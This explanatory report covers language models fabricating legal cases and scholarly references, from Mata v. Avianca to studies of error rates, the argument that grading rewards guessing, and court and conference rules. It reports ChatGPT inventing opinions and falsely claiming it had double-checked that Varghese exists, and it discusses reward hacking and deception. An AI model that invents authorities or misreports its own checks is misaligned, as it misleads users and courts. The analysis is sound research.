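# Fabricated citations, court cases and software packages: what they show about language models beyond their knowledge

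## What a fabricated reference is and how it reaches the public record

A fabricated reference is a court case, scholarly work or software package name that is presented as real but does not exist. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have put invented decisions into legal filings, invented papers into reference lists and invented package names into code. These are one kind of hallucination, the common name for false content that a model states as fact. Most hallucinations disappear with the conversation that produced them, but an invented case in a filed brief stays on the court's docket, where anyone can compare it with the law reports. Fabricated references have therefore become a rare public record of what models do when they lack the answer. They became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court in New York sanctioned two lawyers and their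 firm in June 2023.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, which is known as "tolling", and they needed precedents to support that argument.

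The lawyer doing the research, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from his children and the press, and took it for a very sophisticated search engine. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, published extracts from his later declaration in *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*.

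In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the presiding judge, Castel (2023), reconstructed what Schwartz typed. The first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the convention. ChatGPT replied with general remarks on the treaty and on bankruptcy and said that bankruptcy does pause the limitations period, but it cited no case law. Schwartz then asked for precedents and their holdings in several further prompts, one of which was "show me more cases", and Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

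The brief was filed on March 1, 2023, signed by Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca, who had read it for style but had not looked up any of the authorities. The main precedent it cited was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find several of them either, and in April it ordered the plaintiff's side to produce copies of nine decisions. Schwartz got two from his research service and could not find one, which existed only as a citation inside *Varghese*. For the other six he went back to ChatGPT, which generated what looked like partial opinions, and LoDuca filed those under oath.

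A careful reader can tell that the opinions are fake. The *Varghese* opinion opens with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switches to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy changes from one chapter of the code to another without explanation. The opinion's docket number and its page in the law reports each belong to a different case. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish", and the clerk of the appeals court confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010.

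Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, transcribed the screenshots of the exchange. The first reply was that *Varghese* is a real case. When Schwartz asked for the source, ChatGPT produced an apology and the statement that "upon double-checking" the case "does indeed exist" and is available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law. A further reply was that the other cases were real too. As Willison pointed out, ChatGPT had no way to double-check. People asked "are you sure?" very often answer that they have checked, and the model produced the likely continuation of such an exchange.

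It is unclear whether the assurance misled Schwartz, because he gave conflicting accounts of when he asked for it. His affidavit of May 25 suggested that he had asked before one of the two filings. His declaration of June 6 said that he asked after May 4, when the court had already threatened sanctions and he strongly suspected that *Varghese* was fake. Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith. If the June account is true, the assurance is still good evidence about the model, but it doesn't explain how the fake cases got into the brief.

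Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable, and required them to send letters to their client and to each judge named as the author of an invented opinion. He penalized the lawyers for their later conduct as well as the original mistake, writing that "the record now would look quite different" if they had told the truth when Avianca first questioned the cases.

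Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to the order as an exhibit. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded the opinion's full text, with live links from the invented citations inside it. A careful lawyer would have used these same databases to check whether the case existed. Within days both companies had replaced the text with an image.

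### How a model writes a reference

Nobody has published a trace of ChatGPT's computation when it produced *Varghese*, but the general process is well understood. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it to the text, and repeats.

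A federal appeals citation consists of a party, "v.", another party, a volume number, "F.3d", a page number, and then the court and year in brackets. After the second party's name a number is overwhelmingly likely, and after the number comes "F.3d". A model that has met this pattern many thousands of times in training will get the form right nearly every time, but it is less reliable on the specific numbers. If training has left one volume number, such as 925, strongly favoured after that particular case name, the model will probably write it. If not, the probabilities are spread over many numbers, and the software picks one anyway. Nothing in this process checks the number against an index, and an unsupported number looks the same on the page as a remembered one.

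Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, give the same account of scholarly references, which also follow rigid templates. The model combines author names, title words and venues that are common in a field into an entry that nobody ever published. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a method of ranking customers by their purchases, and it returned an article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, with volume and page numbers. The article does not exist. The two surnames belong to real co-authors, the opening words of the title come from a different real paper, and the journal is real, but the rest of the title and the volume and page numbers match nothing.

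The same process also produces correct references, so fabricated ones are hard to spot by eye. Niimi had GPT-4.1 generate 100 computer science references and checked each by hand. Among the papers that existed, the match between the generated details and the true ones rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75). Above roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced the record almost word for word. The training data repeat a famous paper's details so often that the true ones are the most likely continuation. A hundred references from one model are too few to establish the exact threshold, but the trend is in the expected direction.

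In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of 108,000 references, which nine open models wrote from memory. They asked for eight citation styles, from APA to IEEE, and the style made no measurable difference to the error rate in any field of the reference. This fits the account above, because the models could produce whichever style was requested regardless of whether the facts were right. Even the best model got every field right in only about one reference in ten. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are not a reliable guide to those of current products. Accuracy was also highest for the first two references in a list and fell sharply after that, which is relevant to Schwartz's request to "show me more cases".

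### Fabrication, misattribution and slips

The *Varghese* opinion cites many authorities, and Castel went through them one by one. *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp.* is a fabrication. No such case exists, and the page given for it belongs to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. The citation to *In re Rimstat* is a misattribution, meaning that it cites a real source for something the source does not contain. The name and page number are correct, but the decision concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct and does not address the bankruptcy question for which the opinion cites it.

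*Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is harder to classify because the Supreme Court did decide a case of that name in 1996, on another question. The opinion cites *Zicherman* as a 2008 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, which made no such decision. The citation is therefore a fabrication, though someone searching by name alone might well have accepted it. According to the UNC Law Library, Lexis now plans to label suspect citations using similar categories: wholly fictional citations, fictional names attached to a real citation, and fictional quotations or holdings attached to real cases. This report calls the last two kinds misattribution.

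Ordinary citation errors also differ from fabrication, because the cited work exists. Xu and colleagues found a 2021 conference paper that cites "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" by Kenny and Keane. The real article has the same authors and venue but a much longer title. Somebody shortened the title, and a reader can still find the article with some effort. They also found a 2025 paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that cites an article on watermarks for source code by Alex Brown and James Wilson in a *Journal of Software Engineering*, but no database lists that article.

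Where a study draws this line can greatly change its headline number. Of Niimi's 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but had some detail wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. One could report that 85 percent were faulty or that 17 percent were invented. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models the title and first author of 931 real papers, with web search switched on, and asked for the full bibliographic entry. They found that 50.9 percent of the entries were correct in every field. Most of the rest were not inventions in the sense used here, because the user had named a real paper. Some had a wrong page or year, while others had the author, title and venue all wrong, which is much closer to fabrication.

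Misattribution may well do more harm than fabrication because it is much harder to catch. Someone has to read the source and judge whether it supports the claim. Whether a source exists is a yes-or-no question with a public answer, and Rao and Callison-Burch count bibliographic data among the few kinds of model output that outside records can settle. Package names are even simpler to check, because a package registry, the public store from which programmers install software by name, either lists a name or does not, although anyone may register a missing name later.

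A match confirms that the work exists, but a failed search may only mean that the index is incomplete. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million citations from published papers through an automated checker, which could not match 2,530 of them. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking those by hand and found that 1,301 were real and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid citations, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong details.

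Even an untraceable reference does not prove that a model wrote it. One of the 603 appears in a paper from a security conference held in summer 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Counts of scholarly references therefore need to measure the excess over baseline, which is the rise in unmatched references above the level before language models came into wide use.

Asking a model to do the checking is a poor substitute. Xu and colleagues showed 13 models from 2024 and 2025 a mix of 50 valid and 50 invalid references and asked for a verdict on each. The average accuracy was 38 percent, where a coin toss would give 50. (A score below chance on a two-way question is strange, and probably has something to do with which entries the researchers chose.)

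### Abstention and refusal

ChatGPT could have replied to Schwartz that it knew of no such case. That would have been an abstention, which means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", for lack of knowledge. Refusal is broader and covers any reply that withholds the requested output, whatever the reason. A chatbot that declines to draft a threatening letter refuses but does not abstain. The difference matters when measuring fabrication because a model can lower its rate of invented references by refusing many requests, including ones it could have answered correctly.

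Abstention was within ChatGPT's range in 2023, only not reliably. When Willison asked it that May for a complete summary of *Varghese*, it sometimes produced a realistic fake, and at other times a reply that it could find no information about the case. The same prompt gave both. (The version Schwartz used some months earlier may have behaved differently.)

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study of the internal workings of one of the company's Claude models, offers some evidence on how this happens. It describes a circuit that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that represent a known entity suppress that circuit and the model answers. The circuit stayed on for the unknown name Michael Batkin, and the model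 declined to answer. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, the model stated, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

The same misfire can occur without tampering, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. If legal questions work in a similar way, one would expect the default to fail on a request about a well-known treaty and a large airline, because both names are familiar. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

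Chen and colleagues looked for a warning signal of this kind in references themselves. They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal activations to separate right from wrong entries within a single field of a reference, such as author names or titles. The classifiers did fairly well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But a classifier trained on author names was close to useless on titles, and the same held for every other pair of fields. So the model contains information that could help it abstain, though apparently not a single marker of an invented reference.

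### From a generated reference to a counted one

A model's failure to abstain becomes a public fact only after several further things have happened. Any count of invented references, whether from courts or from journals, is the product of four quantities:

references written with AI × share invented × share of those that survive checking × share of those that someone detects

Suppose, for illustration, that people write 200,000 references with AI and 5 percent of them, or 10,000, are invented. If 10 percent of the invented references get past the author's checks, 1,000 end up in filings or papers. If readers detect half of those, the public count is 500. The table varies one or two of these quantities at a time.

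| Illustrative scenario | Written with AI | Invented | Survive checking | Detected | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200,000 | 5% | 10% | 50% | 500 |
| Use doubles, invention rate halves | 400,000 | 2.5% | 10% | 50% | 500 |
| Same use and models, every case detected | 200,000 | 5% | 10% | 100% | 1,000 |

In the second row, the models have become twice as reliable, but the count is the same. In the third, the count has doubled even though the models have not changed. The count can therefore rise while models are improving, and it can stay flat when they are not.

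None of the four quantities is easy to observe. Benchmarks exist for the share of references that are invented, and Xu and colleagues measured rates from 14 to 95 percent across 13 models. But they asked for a fixed number of references in a given field. They present the results as a controlled baseline and warn against reading them as real-world rates. A researcher who asks for one famous paper will see fewer invented references than these rates suggest.

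Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers about checking references and got 94 usable responses. Among authors, 41.5 percent admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them, and 76.7 percent of reviewers said they did not inspect references thoroughly. These figures are probably low, because people tend to overstate their own diligence. If models invent fewer references, users could come to trust them and check less, and a larger share of the remaining inventions would then get through.

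Perhaps least is known about how often fabrications are detected. The standard source for court cases is a database kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, which listed 1,058 American cases at the start of June 2026. Willison (2025) stressed in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it includes only cases in which a legal decision confirms the invented material. An opposing lawyer may spot a fake case that never enters the database. Willison's 2023 post quotes a lawyer whose colleague had pointed out nonexistent cases to a small-claims judge, and the judge did not care. A writer for the UNC Law Library, after reading many of the reported decisions, found it "somewhat chilling" that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". Charlotin also counts cases rather than individual inventions, and *Mata* alone contained six invented opinions. The database therefore gives a minimum for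 the number of inventions that reached the courts, but it cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many references lawyers have written with AI.

People interpret this record in three ways. One view is that models invent references because their training and testing reward a guess over an "I don't know", and that they will keep inventing some until those incentives change. A second view blames people who use a model's output without checking it. On this view, models make mistakes as every research tool does, and an invented case reaches a judge only because a professional skipped a check that the job already required. The third view is that the problem is going away, because newer models invent less and because retrieval, which gives a model documents found by search, means it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

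## The view that models are trained to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state this view most fully in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint from three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. They liken a language model to a student taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. In one example of a fabricated reference, they asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning".

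Their argument covers two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and they show that this alone leads to some false statements. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant and try to remove such statements. On this account, developers only partly succeed because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing over answering "I don't know".

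### Why predicting text produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues argue that models would output falsehoods even if every statement in their training text were true. They derive this result by linking the task of generating statements to the task of recognising valid ones.

Imagine a test made up half of true statements, drawn as the training text would supply them, and half of random errors. Any language model can take this test. If it assigns a statement a probability above a certain cutoff, count that as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as "error". The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. In words, the result is:

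share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the test judged wrongly − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − calibration gap

In symbols, e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ. The calibration gap δ is the difference between how often the model generates statements to which it assigns a probability above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, as long as there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

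The proof has two cases. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If the model wrongly rejects true statements, calibration means that it generates low-rated statements about as often as they appear in the training distribution. True statements can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that probability, so the rest must come from false ones.

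Suppose we apply the formula to a person's birthday that never appeared in the training text. Of the 365 candidate statements, one is true and 364 are false. With no information about the date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so it rejects them all. The true statement makes up half the test, so m is 1/2. Since δ is zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7 percent.

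A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly. The theorem therefore applies to pretrained models and doesn't settle how a finished assistant behaves. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets this account beside a more pessimistic one, a proof that no computable model can match the truth on every possible input. A model must therefore fail on some questions, but it can fail by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues answer such claims with the example of a database of questions and answers, plus a calculator, that could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate.

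### Facts that appear only once

How many false statements should one expect? Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had earlier found a lower bound for "arbitrary" facts, those that nothing else in the training text would let a model work out. The 2025 preprint extends it to models that can abstain. The bound rests on a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's log are of species logged only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about one in five. In the same way, the share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates how often a model will face a fact it never saw. In words:

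hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

The full version is e ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ, and it holds with at least 99 percent probability. Here s is the once-seen share, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once among a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, which leaves a floor of roughly 19 percent for a well-calibrated model. With only a million examples, the third term alone subtracts 12 points. The bound is nearly tight, since the preprint proves that some calibrated method gets close to it.

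This seems to apply directly to references. A doctoral thesis or a minor trial-court order may well appear only once in the training text, and its page number is as arbitrary as a birthday. If 30 percent of the works in part of a field appeared only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 30 percent of such details wrong.

But in the *Nature* version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues doubt that most references appear only once in the training data. Authors want readers, so a paper is listed on a personal web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other people's reference lists. Few papers should therefore appear just once, yet references are a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be at fault, because a neural network stores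 titles less reliably than a database would. They compare this to models' errors in counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and got the correct answer, 1.

The evidence on citation counts agrees with them. Niimi found that GPT-4.1's accuracy kept rising until a paper had about 1,200 citations, and *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), also on GPT-4.1 and computer science, puts near-verbatim recall at around 1,000. A paper with a hundred citations is very far from a once-seen fact, and it still falls short of reliable recall. (The prompt in the second study demanded bare structured entries, which in effect ruled out "I don't know", so it measures what the model recalls and not how often it would choose to guess.)

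The theorem's once-seen bound concerns questions about a particular fact, such as who wrote a given paper, but Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, asked for any cases that supported his point. A model could answer such a request using only famous cases, and if no case supports the point, the right answer is that it knows of none. The bound therefore explains wrong details about obscure works better than it explains *Varghese*. The more general inequality does cover *Varghese*, because it applies wherever a model cannot tell a real case name from a plausible fake.

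Chen and colleagues found that author lists were the least accurate part of a reference for every model they tested. This partly fits the distinction between patterns and arbitrary facts, because a model can partly guess a title or venue from the topic, but not the authors' names. But a DOI, the code that identifies a paper online, is just as arbitrary, and the models got DOIs right more often than author lists. Perhaps a list of several names offers more chances for error.

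### Why grading rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing raises a model's expected score even when it has only a 1 percent chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining.

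They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below show the scores for the same answers with a penalty of 1 or 3 points for each error.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
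| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, although it makes more than three times as many errors. The researchers then added an instruction that only correct answers would count. GPT-5-mini's non-answers fell from 63.2 to 1.5 percent, while its errors rose to 76.7 percent and its accuracy to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2. So the two models had about the same knowledge and differed mainly in how readily they guessed. This is probably the best evidence for the view, because one instruction nearly quadrupled the error rate of a model whose knowledge had not changed.

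The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. If the model should abstain below a confidence level t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2, and the *Nature* version gives 3.) A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60 percent sure loses 0.6. A lawyer might want t = 0.99, which makes the penalty 99 points.

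Such scoring might change what developers choose. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The safeguard cut errors in all four models, but it also cut accuracy, from 49 to 42 percent for GPT-5. A developer going by accuracy, the usual score, would have dropped it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

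Another result from the same experiment fits the view less well. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. Either the models keep guessing out of habit despite an explicit warning, or they are bad at judging how likely they are to be right, and the experiment can't show which.

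The argument is weakest in linking benchmark grading to how models behave. The *Nature* version states that developers in effect optimize scores throughout development. Three of its four authors did this work at OpenAI and are well placed to know, but the paper doesn't measure how much a benchmark's grading changes the resulting model. Vempala, in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical".

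The link is even weaker for references. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. With open questions, guessing raises the score only if the model has some idea of the answer. A case citation made up from nothing has almost no chance of matching a real case, so under right-or-wrong grading it scores about zero, the same as an abstention. None of the ten benchmarks mainly tests naming papers or cases, either. Grading would have to act indirectly, with a model learning to always answer where guessing raises its score and carrying that habit over to requests where it doesn't. That seems plausible, but it is an extra assumption.

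Human ratings can encourage guessing more directly. Developers often post-train a model against a reward model, an automatic scorer that imitates human raters. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models inherit the raters' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. A rater who does not look up *Varghese* sees a helpful reply with a precise citation and will likely prefer it to an admission that the model knows of no such case.

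### How a familiar name switches off abstention

Anthropic's work on Claude suggests where inside a model the choice between guessing and abstaining might be made. Its researchers traced how the model declines to answer by default and suppresses that default when it recognises a name. They also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, and it continued with "pickleball". In the chat format, it had declined to answer. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training, which in this case made the model guess less.

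They then looked at a mistake the model made without any tampering. Asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not write it. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it could not confidently name one. On the Karpathy question, some of the features that normally signal a known answer were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

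Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, similarly found internal signals for known and unknown entities in Google's pretrained Gemma models. These signals also controlled whether the chat version declined to answer. Adjusting them could make the chat version refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. Ferrando et al. infer that chat training repurposed existing signals.

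If familiarity controls abstention, failures should be most common on requests about prominent researchers, major courts and popular programming tools. But the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic's researchers had to push features well beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and switching on the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers also did not test whether right-or-wrong grading had set the point at which familiarity overrides the default.

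These findings count against one reply to Kalai and colleagues, *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which argues that better benchmarks cannot solve the problem because the fault lies in the architecture. It says a model has no mechanism for detecting that it lacks grounds for a statement, so even a model rewarded for abstaining could not tell when to do it. Taken literally, that is wrong, because both research groups found such a mechanism and could operate it. The paper's better point is that abstention is itself a learned pattern that certain contexts trigger, and the Claude circuit looks much like that. But a learned pattern would still serve a lawyer well if the right contexts triggered it.

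### Whether models can spot their own inventions

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's own answers could reveal an invented reference. They asked six models to list five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for the exact titles. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8 percent of its 1,000 titles, the ChatGPT model of the time 59.6 percent, GPT-3 73.6 percent, and the three Llama 2 models between 66 and 77 percent. These models and their rates are long out of date, but the method is still used.

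The researchers checked each title in two ways. For the direct check, they asked the model ten times whether the work existed and took the share of yes answers. For the indirect check, they borrowed the police practice of questioning witnesses separately and asked the model three times, in separate sessions, who had written the work. The answers tended to agree when the work was real and to name different people when it was invented.

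Both checks worked well for GPT-4. The indirect check scored 0.88 and the best direct check 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and combining the two did better still. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama model, the indirect check worked better than the direct ones. The indirect check failed when an invented title resembled a real one. For example, GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and all three times credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

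Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the fault might lie less in what a model has learned than in how it generates answers, since the same model had information that could have exposed the invention. That fits the view that models are trained to guess. The double-answer safeguard in the *Nature* version is based on their check, and it still reduced errors on models from late 2025. However, the models that Xu and colleagues asked to judge references did worse than chance. Those models judged a set that the researchers had chosen, whereas Agrawal's judged titles they had generated themselves, with repeated sampling. A single verdict from a chatbot is a much weaker check than agreement between several separate answers.

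### What "optimising for" means here

People often say that a language model optimises for a plausible answer. The *Nature* version includes a diagram with a similar claim about next-word prediction, that it "optimizes plausibility, not correctness". Does this add anything to the plainer statement that models predict likely text?

Saying that a model optimises for plausible text adds very little to a description of pretraining. Developers optimise the model by adjusting it to raise the probability of the training text, so a well-trained model outputs likely text, and "plausible" is another word for likely.

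In post-training, by contrast, developers reward outputs that score or rate well, and these may not be the outputs that the original training text would make likely. The preprint reproduces a comparison from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, but matched less well after reinforcement learning. If post-training counts as part of what makes text likely, the phrase "likely text" fits any output. The claim that models are optimised for answers that look good is more informative, because it predicts that, with knowledge held equal, a model rewarded for confident answers will invent more references than one rewarded for admitting ignorance.

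None of the evidence here supports a third, stronger reading, that the model itself looks for an answer the reader will believe. To deceive someone, a model would need to represent a reference as false and produce it in order to be believed. In the Karpathy case, the model's internal signals mistakenly marked the answer as known. Agrawal and colleagues say that a model "knows" its references are invented, but they put the word in quotation marks and mean that separate sessions give inconsistent answers. No single session contains that comparison. Chen and colleagues' classifiers show that a researcher can extract information about errors from a model, but not that the model uses it. ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked *Varghese* looks more like a lie, because it was a false report of what ChatGPT had done, but Willison's explanation of it requires no aim to mislead.

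This doesn't rule out deception in other settings. Evidence of deception would be that a model internally represented a reference as invented while writing it, and that it invented more references when the reader seemed unlikely to check.

### What would count against the view

The main rival explanation is that models lack knowledge. Xu and colleagues found that online search, step-by-step prompting and the number of references requested had no consistent effect on how often models invented references, and they read this as a limit on what models know about the literature. Lack of knowledge explains why a model doesn't give the right reference, but not why it invents one. Models can decline to answer, as GPT-5-mini did on 63 percent of SimpleQA questions.

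*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for answering instead of abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. (Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the scorer wanted.) The study compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve either, so its capability stays nearly constant while the honest reply changes. The study also measures whether post-training, the wording of the prompt and the model's internal state affect fabrication in the direction the reward explanation predicts.

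The most direct test would be to post-train two copies of the same pretrained model, one with right-or-wrong grading and the other with a penalty for errors, and then ask both for references on obscure topics. If both invented references equally often, that would be strong evidence against the view. It would also count against the view if pretrained models and their post-trained versions invented references at the same rate, since post-training would then have made no difference.

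Some evidence already counts against the strongest form of the view, that invention cannot fall much until the benchmarks change. The *Nature* version acknowledges that hallucination rates have dropped substantially since the early models, and right-or-wrong grading remained the norm over those years. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini, which abstains so often that it scores lower on accuracy than an older model. Developers can evidently accept a lower score on a right-or-wrong test in exchange for fewer errors. The incentive to guess is real, but it is one of several pressures, and nobody has yet measured how much of the invention in references it accounts for.

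## The view that the fault lies in unchecked use

Courts, conferences and publishers mostly treat an invented reference as a failure by the person who signed the document. They take for granted that language models invent things, and argue that an invented case or paper enters the record only when somebody signs a document without looking up its references. If they are right, these incidents are mainly evidence about how people use models.

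### What courts require of a signer

American federal courts derive the duty from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates ChatGPT by decades. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its arguments have a basis in law. Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata* under this rule but accepted that lawyers may properly use a reliable AI tool. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the rule requires lawyers at least to read the authorities they cite, and so confirm that those authorities exist.

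The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) gives the reasoning at more length. A Divisional Court of two judges dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions in a claim for temporary housing. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. They compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work.

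The duty applies wherever the fake came from. The barrister denied using AI for her research, though she later said that she might have picked up AI summaries from a search engine. The court never established how the five cases got into her document, but it still referred her to her regulator. She argued that the legal principles were sound and that other cases supported them, which the judges said "entirely misses the point". They also recalled an earlier case, not involving AI, in which a barrister went to prison for having a fake authority put before a court and was disbarred in 2008.

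The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) wrote the duty into its court rules in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. Under the amended rule, everyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, promises that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After hearing from the signer, judges may punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Signers promise that there are good grounds for a filing only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new promise has no such qualification, so on its wording a signer who sincerely believed a fake case was real has still broken it.

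The amended rule, in force since June 15, 2026, does not mention AI. Several local courts in Florida had been ordering people to disclose their use of AI, and the state Supreme Court banned such orders because the obligations differed from court to court. Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) describes the change as reinforcing a pre-AI duty to verify legal authorities.

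### What conferences and arXiv require of authors

Machine learning conferences have reached much the same position on responsibility, though some also want disclosure. ICLR, one of the largest, required authors at its 2026 meeting to disclose any use of a language model and made them responsible for whatever it produced, even if that was an entire piece of research. When complaints about model-written submissions mounted, ICLR said it was rejecting papers with hallucinated references without further review. It used detection software to flag suspicious papers, but acted only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence. Reviewers who cited invented works in very poor reviews risked having their own papers rejected.

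The newer ICLR *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a disclosure section. Oddly, it only recommends disclosing the use of a model to find literature or format references, which are probably the uses most likely to introduce a fake citation.

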